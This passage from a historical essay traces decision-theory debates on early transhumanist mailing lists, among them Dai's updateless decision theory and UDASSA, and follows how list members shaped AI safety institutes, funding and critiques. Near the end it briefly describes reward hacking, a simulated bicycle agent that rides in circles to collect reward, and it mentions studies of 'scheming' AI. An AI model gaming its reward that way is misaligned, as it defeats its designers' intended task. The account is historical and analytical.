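Dai had reached a similar conclusion by another route in February 2001. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, he tried to avoid the reference class altogether. He imagined an oracle built to promote some goal by answering questions. It isn't conscious, so it belongs to no reference class. Before answering, it simulates all possible worlds, finds every instance of itself facing the same question, and works out what would happen if they all gave the same answer. It then gives the answer that best promotes its goal. Dai argued that people could do this too. Someone betting on a hidden coin doesn't need to ask how likely heads is, because indistinguishable copies of that person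 exist in both heads worlds and tails worlds. The person only has to compare what happens if all the copies bet on heads with what happens if they all bet on tails.

Mallah replied that the person still needs to know whether the heads worlds or the tails worlds have more measure. He also warned that if the oracle's simulations were too accurate, they would contain conscious thoughts, so someone who only wanted advice about buying vegetables might create a peculiar set of worlds. Dai answered that the oracle's makers could program it to disregard any such thoughts, and that nobody could refute this choice on objective grounds. That may be true, but it would not help the simulated minds. A month after Mallah's warning, Bostrom told the Extropians that a mind might harm people by imagining them.

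That December Dai proposed that measure is not a fact about the world at all. In *relevance of the real measure* (Dai, 2001), universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has 0.1. You can win $10 in A at the price of losing $10 in B. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth

0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8,

so most people would take it. But someone who cared only about what happens in B would refuse, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. He suggested that all possible universes simply exist, and that a measure states how much a person cares about each.

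Finney objected that you are likely to find yourself in A. "You can't just choose whatever reality you like," he wrote. Dai pointed out that people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. Finney also gave the example of two simulated worlds, one run nine times as often as the other, but Dai wasn't persuaded, because the people inside would notice no difference. Each had found a weakness in the other's view. Finney couldn't say how a high-measure life would differ for the person living it, and if Dai was right, no theory of everything could show that a person who always bet on B had made a mistake.

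The list didn't have the mathematics it needed for the next steps. In April 2002, Dai recommended two articles in a post titled *decision theory papers*. In one, the economist Barton Lipman modeled agents who don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. In the other, the physicist David Deutsch tried to derive the probabilities in quantum theory from rules for rational choice. Lipman's subject mattered because, if every mathematical structure exists, the effects of your choice are mathematical facts you haven't yet worked out.

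In June, Dai, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, tried to show that Bostrom's rule gives bad advice to copies. A later and simpler version has two copies of you, A and B, who must choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. The prizes go to the original:

| | Copy A wins you | Copy B wins you |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose option 1 | A good TV | A stereo |
| Both choose option 2 | A worse TV | A good TV |

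You like even the worse TV better than the stereo, but you would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. If each copy treats itself as a random one of the two and values only its own prize, it picks option 2, and you end up with two TVs. Dai first blamed the self-sampling assumption, but retracted this after realizing he had ignored game theory. Each copy should consider what the other will do and value the two prizes together, which leads both to choose option 1.

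Finney took the discussion closer to what Dai eventually proposed. He asked whether it would be rational for someone whose two copies are going to play a prisoner's dilemma to "firmly decide beforehand to cooperate." In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that Finney's message came close to some of the ideas in Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

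Some members doubted that any of these ideas affected real choices. May (2003) wrote in *Quantum Decision Theory* that he would do his best in the only universe he would ever have contact with, and that he assumed his counterparts in other universes were doing the same.

By March 2006 Dai had reduced the problem to five steps. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked the reader to think of a decision maker as a mathematical structure that exists inside larger ones. Ideally, it would:

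1. identify the structure that is itself at this moment;
2. find all the larger structures that contain it;
3. decide which of those it cares about;
4. work out what each of its options would lead to in each of them;
5. take the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

None of these steps involves the probability of being one observer or another. Brent Meeker thought Dai was placing the decision maker both inside the mathematics and outside it, making choices. Dai replied that a structure can make choices because it can't deduce them in advance. If it had a method for predicting its own decisions, someone could build a machine that used the method on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Bruno Marchal, another regular on the email list, thought the first step was impossible because people could identify the structure that corresponds to their own experience only by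 a lucky guess.

### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

In September 2007 Dai explained to the everything-list why he no longer accepted UDASSA. His first message, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, described a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded you and will never let you out, but offers to support your family if you win a game. He rolls a ten-sided die, and you guess whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer.

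The ten sides of the die can be treated as ten universes. The universe with the 0 contains 91 of you and the other nine contain one each, so 91 of the 100 observers are in the universe where the answer is yes. According to UDASSA, as Dai understood it, you should be 91% sure that the die shows 0. But if you say no, your family gets the money in nine universes instead of one. Dai would say no, because he cares about his family and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

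Two readers of the repost defended the 91% probability. One pointed out that the family collects once per universe, not once per copy. If 91 copies share the credit for one payment, saying yes is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 of a payment to each observer, and saying no is worth 0.09. Saying no is therefore worth nine times as much, as Dai found. His example therefore shows only that you can make the right choice without the probability, not that the probability is wrong.

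One reader also doubted that UDASSA gives 91%. If a program finds you by specifying "copy number 37", the extra bits needed to state the number cancel the gain from having more copies. If it instead gives a position in space, each copy has its own address and the measures add up. Whether "copies count", as Finney assumed, depends on which kind of address is shorter.

Dai's second message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), was about the universal distribution itself. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, and there are infinitely many universal computers to choose from. *Absolute measure* (Thisell, 2000) had already made this point with an imaginary machine that prints the transcript of *The Phantom Menace* whenever the first bit is 1, which gives that transcript a measure of at least one half. Finney answered that the measures from any two universal computers agree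 up to a constant factor, which is true, but the factor can be large. A machine that saved Bob four bits would give him twice Alice's measure instead of an eighth of it.

The distribution also gives zero probability to anything no program could produce, such as a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Finney acknowledged this challenge in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), less than a week after he described UDASSA to the list. Dai feared that people would program the theory into an AI, which could then never believe in such a device whatever evidence it saw. Marchal replied that even a simple system of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could accept that mathematical proof and still be unable to believe that a physical device of this kind exists.

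### Updateless decision theory

Dai presented the new theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). He explained that he was writing because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon. He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and has to return an output Y. Any program that runs S, or an exact equivalent of S, on X will receive the same Y, so S chooses for all of its copies at once. Dai treated a universe as a program that contains S. For each possible Y, S estimates how all the programs it cares about would run if it returned that Y. It then returns the Y that leads to the best overall result.

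The theory is "updateless" because S never uses X to revise how likely or how important each program is. The case that shows the difference best is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had published on LessWrong that March. Omega, a being that predicts people very accurately, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. In Dai's version you start with $100, so if Omega predicts perfectly you end up with:

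| Your policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Once the coin has landed heads, a follower of either standard theory of rational choice, causal or evidential, drops the tails column and is left choosing between keeping $100 and losing it. LessWrong's account is that followers of both theories refuse to pay, although they would have agreed beforehand that paying was the better policy. An agent using updateless decision theory still counts both columns, so it pays. This can be worthwhile even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Being willing to pay costs $100 in half the cases and can win $10,000 in the other half, so it is worthwhile if it adds more than one percentage point to the chance that Omega predicts you would pay.

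Someone who pays gives up $100 for a version of themselves who, if there is only one universe, doesn't exist. This would have seemed less strange on the everything-list, where both versions were considered real. The standard theories can also recommend paying if the person can't rule out being the simulation that Omega runs to make its prediction, since paying may then earn the real person $10,000.

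An agent that follows the theory still responds to evidence, even though it doesn't update its probabilities. In Dai's example, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent says 4/9 after one red ball, which is the same answer that ordinary updating gives.

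Dai soon had to correct the theory. Suppose that Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and gives each $10 if they choose different letters, A or B. The first version of the theory picks the best output for each number separately, so both copies may settle on A and get nothing. In February 2010 Dai had the agent pick a whole policy f, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states this version formally. The agent chooses the f with the largest value of

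EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a way all the programs might run, U(E) is how good that would be, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. Copies that follow "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" always get the money.

### Christiano's rediscovery

On 2 April 2011 Paul Christiano, who later led the work on training AI systems from human preferences, posted *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* on LessWrong. Christiano (2011) proposed what he thought was a new idea, that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of the computation behind it. Dai commented that this had been his main approach until he "gave it up in favor of UDT", and linked to Finney's summary. Christiano added a note that his idea was exactly the same as UDASSA and that it was a shame the arguments weren't more widespread. Nine days later he credited Dai in a second post.

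Christiano had not come across UDASSA, although it had been in a public archive for twelve years and he was working on the same problem on the website where Dai was writing. Other ideas from the lists spread through people who kept repeating them, but Dai had stopped defending this one. The rediscovery also suggests that UDASSA is a natural next step for anyone who starts, as Christiano did, from Tegmark's mathematical universes and a preference for short programs.

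Christiano also defended the part of the theory that conflicts with substrate independence. If an upload is running on a computer two atoms thick, splitting the computer into two layers turns one upload into two, though hardly anything has physically changed. In UDASSA, each layer takes about one more bit to specify than the original computer did, which halves its measure, so the total measure stays the same.

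Christiano knew why Dai had moved on from the theory, but he kept it. In the comments he wrote that he cared only about experiences, so he needed to know how much weight to give each one. Dai cared about outcomes in the world, such as whether the family gets its money, which can be judged without counting observers. When a reader asked which universal computer he would use, Christiano admitted he had no idea how to choose one.

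### Objections to updateless decision theory

Dai avoided having to find one correct measure by letting each agent decide how much it cares about each universe. Agents that weight the universes differently will make different choices, and the theory provides no way to settle which is right. Marchal's and Finney's complaints about Dai's earlier proposals therefore apply to this one too.

The theory also relies on what Dai called a "mathematical intuition" to estimate the effects of each possible output, and he left how it works as an open problem. An agent has to work out what would follow if S returned Y, even when S may be certain to return something else. This is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles, which LessWrong still describes as not properly formalized.

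Even a good mathematical intuition could cause trouble. In another case from Dai's repost, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and one has vastly more time to think. While working out the consequences of its options, that agent is likely to simulate the other and learn what it will do. It then has nothing to gain by cooperating, so it betrays the other. In 2011 Dai proposed a further version in which agents choose what program to turn themselves into and how long to think first, but when he reposted it he said he wasn't very happy with it.

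The philosopher William MacAskill published a more intuitive objection in 2019. He aimed it at functional decision theory, a close relative that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had set out in 2017, but it also applies to Dai's theory. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that would kill you. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If your policy is to take the left box, she will almost always predict that and leave the bomb out. The policy therefore saves $100 and almost never kills you, so the theory recommends it unless you value your life at more than about $10²⁶. MacAskill thought it obvious that you should pay the $100.

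A defender can answer that people who follow this policy hardly ever see a bomb. That is a good reason to want to be such a person before the predictor makes her prediction, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to burn to death once you are looking at the bomb. Someone who rejects it at that point should probably also refuse to pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

Academic philosophers have paid more attention to functional decision theory than to Dai's version. Ben Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. UDASSA is still discussed mostly on blogs. In his 2021 post *On the Universal Distribution*, Carlsmith found part of the case for the universal distribution appealing but wasn't sure it justified the version people actually use. LessWrong users were still linking to Dai's 2009 post in March 2026.

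The central idea of updateless decision theory, choosing a policy instead of a single act, is older than the lists. *Timeline of decision theory* notes that David Gauthier argued for it in 1994 and that Christopher Meacham independently published a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010. Dai's contribution was to apply the idea to programs that may have many copies. He worked toward this for years on the everything-list before publishing it on LessWrong.

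## How the ideas reached institutes and research agendas

Few people outside the email lists read old messages; Paul Christiano, for example, missed Wei Dai's early theory of observers. Most ideas therefore had to reach researchers in other ways. List members founded institutes, wrote for books and blogs, and persuaded a few rich readers to fund the work.

### Members found institutes

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously, and the Extropians' radical libertarianism made that harder. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2002 strategy paper by the sociologist James Hughes, who later ran the association. Hughes told transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", emphasize safety, and accept that governments had to help make new technologies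 safe and available to everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and soon hired Anders Sandberg. Several people could now work full time on questions they had previously argued about in their spare time. From 2006 the Oxford institute sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong in 2009.

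The institutes needed donors and developed an argument for giving that effective altruists later popularized. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It reasoned that a superhuman AI could cure diseases and end hunger, so building one would be cheaper than tackling each problem separately.

Bostrom gave a different reason in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that settling our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. This sounds like an argument for hurrying, but he concluded that making sure people survive to settle it at all matters far more. Suppose that settlement would last a billion years, with equally many people in each. A delay of d years loses d/1,000,000,000 of the total, while lowering the risk of extinction by p percentage points gains p/100 of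 it. One percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

"Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2003 paper, argued that, on a utilitarian view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In 1998 he had asked Yudkowsky to wait only a year. The larger figure depends on counting it as a loss when a possible person never exists, which many philosophers reject. It also doesn't help a donor find a project that would lower the risk by one percentage point.

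### Two chapters and four lists

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters, one about AI and the other about biases in how people judge risks. He wrote them for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that Oxford University Press published in 2008. People discussed the drafts on SL4, extropy-chat, the World Transhumanist Association's list and a list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

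The argument with Bill Hibbard about smiley faces started there. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) explained on 6 June why he had wanted a journal article to quote. The book's editors had asked him to name people, but he had met most of the arguments he was answering only in conversation or on email lists, and he thought it unfair to judge an email written in half an hour by journal standards. He would have preferred to criticize AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because he thought it was the only proposal precise enough that its author couldn't evade criticism, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

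Hibbard was therefore criticized in print largely because he had submitted his idea to peer review, while people who had made similar mistakes by email were not. The lists provided a kind of review, and Yudkowsky asked members for outside opinions on whether his use of the quotation was fair. But the reviewers were volunteers who already followed the subject and had no power to reject a chapter.

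### Readers with money

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008. The two met in California in March 2009 and talked for four hours. In a later talk to AI researchers, Tallinn recalled that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was already the Singularity Institute's biggest donor, but that almost no other influential person paid attention. Tallinn decided to lend the argument his reputation. In a Copenhagen taxi, he told the philosopher Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn joked that answering the question "existential risks? says who?" was the centre's main contribution.

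The institute's research had little to do with Tallinn's decision. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities for donors, asked him whether the institute had produced any useful papers or tools. Tallinn said he knew little about its output and that its most important contribution was pointing out the problem, according to the transcript the two men edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

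Tallinn's other plan was to invest in AI companies so that he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety. One of them was DeepMind, which was already connected to the lists through its co-founder Shane Legg. Legg had worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind and written his doctoral thesis under Hutter. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about fifty people at a British transhumanist meeting in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like AI by the early 2020s, and the promising ones to get access to the largest supercomputers. He also expected there to be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" still. He was right about the theory and the computers, although the leading systems are not close copies of the brain. In *System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023), he said he had been thinking about AGI safety for some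 twenty years, which dates his interest to the time of SL4.

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. That August, Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. A profile published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him stalling before he said aloud that he wanted to build AGI. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, quotes an account in which Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference, which Thiel was funding, and secured his backing. Tallinn approached Hassabis early in 2011, invested, and joined the board, but he pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

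The links to OpenAI are less direct. Sam Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to slow AGI development, but his claim about DeepMind fits the other evidence.

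Some critics of the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had as much influence on research as its admirers. In October 2013 Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) opens with Karnofsky explaining that the three of them kept telling one another how bad the institute's strategy was. Three years later Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits that paper with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems:

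1. An AI causes harmful side effects while doing its task.
2. It earns its reward without doing the task.
3. People can't afford to check everything it does.
4. It tries something dangerous while learning.
5. It meets situations unlike those in its training.

An engineer could work on any of these without believing in superintelligence.

Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. When Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, Tallinn led the first funding round of $124 million. These donors paid for much of the research on AI risk, and some also helped fund the companies whose products the researchers worry about. Tallinn thought he could do more good from inside the companies. Whether he did depends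 on how fast DeepMind and Anthropic would have grown without people like him, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### What the lists' habits might explain

Today's researchers share several working habits with the members of the email lists. They may have learned these habits from the lists, or both groups may have adopted them for the same reasons. Each row of the table describes evidence that would help distinguish between these explanations.

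| Habit on the lists | Later habit it might explain | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could join, and nobody reviewed most messages | Publishing on forums before journals, or instead of them | Researchers who came through LessWrong do it more than colleagues in the same laboratory who did not |
| Long arguments from first principles, thought experiments and few experiments | Theories about ideal agents | The theorists kept at it after they could run experiments |
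| Numerical guesses | Forecasts and personal estimates of the risk of catastrophe | Early forecasters cite list members more than academic work on forecasting |
| Coined words | Jargon that outsiders find hard to follow | The archives contain the first uses, and older academic terms existed |
| Libertarian, mostly male and technical members | Private funding, a preference for technical solutions and neglect of politics | Researchers recruited from other backgrounds choose different problems |

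The first row has the best evidence. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. An SL4 member could have given the same answers. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, attributes the lack of such papers to the pace of AI, saying three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Other machine-learning researchers also post their papers before review. The Alignment Forum isn't fully open, since new members must first earn the trust of existing ones.

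Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. With only ten papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded all ten alone. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show whether safety research is checked less often than other machine-learning research.

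Theory dominated the lists partly because members had no machine to experiment on. Tallinn urged safety researchers to write code and build formal models so that people would stop mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling", and he praised MIRI for starting to do this. A research map from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, includes "Vingean reflection". Vernor Vinge had argued that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do, and researchers in this area study how an AI could still trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The map also covers formal verification of software, an established part of computer science.

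Much of the field turned to experiments once language models became available, so earlier work was probably theoretical more because there were no machines to test than because researchers preferred armchair reasoning. The lists may still influence what researchers choose to test. Transformer cites a group of scientists who compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the apes did. The scientists warned that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect AI to be dangerous might similarly read too much danger into what AI systems do.

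Numerical guesses were common on the lists, such as Yudkowsky's one chance in ten thousand for built-in values and his 60% against 20% for relinquishment. Researchers and executives now give similar figures for the risk of catastrophe. Hanson had a part in this, because by around 1990 he was proposing markets in which people bet on scientific questions. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting and scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s, independently of the Extropians. The important difference is that Tetlock scored the forecasts. A forecaster who says 70% on many questions can check whether about 70% of those events happened, but nobody can check a guess about human extinction that way.

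The archives can be used to date the coined terms. "Hard takeoff" and the paperclip maximizer lasted, "Sysop" fell out of use, and "alignment" largely replaced "Friendly AI". A shared vocabulary saves time among people who know it, but it can make it harder to notice work that others have already done. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

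The makeup of the membership changed less than its politics. When Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong readers in 2009, 160 of the 166 who replied were men. This imbalance may have affected which problems seemed interesting, but nobody has compared the choices of men and women with similar training. Government agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, which explains the reliance on rich donors more simply than libertarianism does. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

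### Three scholarly accounts

Social scientists have studied the later AI safety community more closely than the email lists. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined four of its activities and concluded that they reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get advice from a forum, take a job at an AI company, and read safety papers from the same forum after work.

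Shazeda Ahmed says in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) that her team began work in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency money was about to give a small, close community far more influence. Some computer science professors took grants from his foundation to get time off from teaching, without asking what he believed. Ahmed also met people who wore effective altruist clothing but told her they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas.

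The study explains well how the community recruits and keeps people. It deliberately excludes parallel communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than string theory or AI ethics, for example. It also dates the community's origins to the early 2000s, which omits the Extropians' first decade. Ahmed has since interviewed alignment researchers and was due to present preliminary findings in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center (2025). Interviews can reveal disagreements that don't appear in published papers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 conversations with experts, found more dissent from the field's traditional views than expected.

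In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, compares mainly American writings from the 1960s onward about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence with the political ideas of their time. Taillandier distinguishes three pictures of the future. In the "Promethean" one, free individuals remake themselves with technology. In the "spontaneous" one, progress comes from markets, which put scattered knowledge to use. In the "scalar" one, people add up everyone's interests over a very long period and choose the best total. *Astronomical Waste* is an almost pure example of the scalar picture.

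Taillandier treats all three as forms of postwar liberalism. If this is right, the change from Extropian optimism to worry about extinction was an argument within one political tradition, and "libertarian" describes only part of what the lists passed on. The method shows which ideas resemble each other and what their authors were reading, but it is less suited to showing which ideas influenced funding or changed a researcher's plans.

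Gleiberman follows the same change but sees a strategy behind it, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that transhumanists learned to present their goals first as humanitarian and then as safety, while still promoting the same technologies. The best evidence for this is Hughes's strategy paper and the similarity between Extropian goals in the 1980s and the projects that Bankman-Fried's foundation offered to fund in 2022. But Hughes openly recommended changing policy as well as image. Bostrom's caution also looks sincere, since he was already arguing for it on the Extropians list in 1998, when it won him no credit with his readers.

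### Carrico, TESCREAL and the replies

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, was one of the sharpest critics of transhumanists while the lists were still active. In 2007 he objected to what he called their "superlative" way of talking about technology, in which they described medicine as leading to immortality and software as leading to a godlike mind. He thought this way of talking satisfied religious longings and distracted people from the politics of existing technologies.

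One of his opponents conceded that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists and that some had made absurdly early predictions, but argued that many movements resemble religions in some way, so the resemblance doesn't show whether a claim about AI is true. A later article, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), cites the anthropologist Beth Singler's work on implicitly religious thought experiments at LessWrong. The best-known is Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. Its religious pattern is easy to recognize, but few safety researchers base their work on it.

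Critics also mocked an SL4 member who reproached himself in 2004 for nearly destroying the world by trying to write an AI over Christmas. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes a convert, perhaps the same man, who lamented that he had "almost destroyed the world", and calls this sort of reaction a trap. The critics were right that some members overestimated their own importance, but their argument was weaker when they judged the whole subject by its most excitable amateurs. Carrico's opponent had a better idea and offered to pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions. Katja Grace and colleagues ran such a survey in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

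The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote the best-known recent critique. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope of spreading immortal minds through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics, that the prejudices of eugenics survive in the movement, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

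The lists supply some evidence for this. In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a message he had sent to the Extropians in the 1990s that asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Many members also wanted to improve human abilities by technical means. Most wanted individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas the eugenicists of the early twentieth century had states decide who could have children. Gebru and Torres still need to show that the old prejudices affected particular decisions about AI, because one man's message isn't enough to establish that.

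Torres, who belonged to the movement for ten years, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. The claim about the companies is partly true of DeepMind, given Legg's talk and the way Hassabis met Thiel. The claim about AGI is much harder to defend, because the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already set out the goal of building machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence.

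Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 to an early version of the argument, comparing it to a conspiracy theory. Others point out that the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Gebru and Torres can answer that both men expect superintelligence to decide humanity's future. That similarity is real, but the label is little help in predicting what either man will do. Tallinn gave programmers a more general answer, that an argument precise enough to turn into computer code should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. Few arguments about AI risk are that precise, so it is still reasonable to ask who benefits from the vague parts.

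The critics have an insularity problem too. The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*. Its editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work, after other venues had found some of the papers too negative. This arrangement resembles the one people criticize in AI safety, though it doesn't make the papers wrong. Both papers remain influential, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on them. It adds that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, a criticism that doesn't depend on any connection to the Extropians.

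### Researchers who came by another road

Computer scientists also worried, independently of the lists, about machines pursuing the wrong goals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni published a paper on how to stop planning software from causing harm while pursuing its goal. A year later, in the first edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded.

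Some of this work was more exact than anything on the lists. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected a reward whenever it approached and paid nothing for moving away. The next year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved how to avoid this. Give every state s a score Φ(s), and let the bonus for moving from s to s′ be

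γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the rate at which the program discounts future rewards. A bonus of this form never changes which behavior is best. Suppose that γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the target in meters. Riding ten meters closer earns 10 and riding back costs 10, so a circle earns nothing. In the same winter that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether to build values into a superintelligence, these researchers were solving a small part of the problem of specifying one.

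In 2008 and 2009 the main American association for AI research convened a panel on long-term risks, but its members were mostly skeptical of an intelligence explosion and didn't share the lists' alarm. At about the same time Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, argued for instrumental convergence, before Bostrom gave it that name. He is often cited as an independent source for the idea, but he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. Anyone looking for a tradition wholly separate from the lists has to look before about 2007.

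Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, became worried through his own field. When he left Google in 2023, he explained that many copies of one network can pool what each has learned, which human brains can't do. This had convinced him that digital minds might soon surpass ours. That May he and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Legg signed it too, as did Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The signatures don't show how each person became worried. Interviewers could ask them when they first took the danger seriously and what they had been reading. Their answers would be better evidence of the lists' influence than any account of how one ideology descended from another.

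## What the archives and the later literature leave out

Interviews would also help because the archives are incomplete. The Extropians list ran for five years without a public archive, and parts of the later record are missing or hard to find. These gaps affect some members more than others, so readers can credit the wrong person with an idea.

### The missing years

On 25 July 1996, More told members in *The Extropian Principles* (1996) that the list had moved to a new server and that their messages were now appearing in an archive. Nine days later he confirmed that there was no archive for the first five years. He suggested that members repost their best old messages, with the permission of anyone they quoted.

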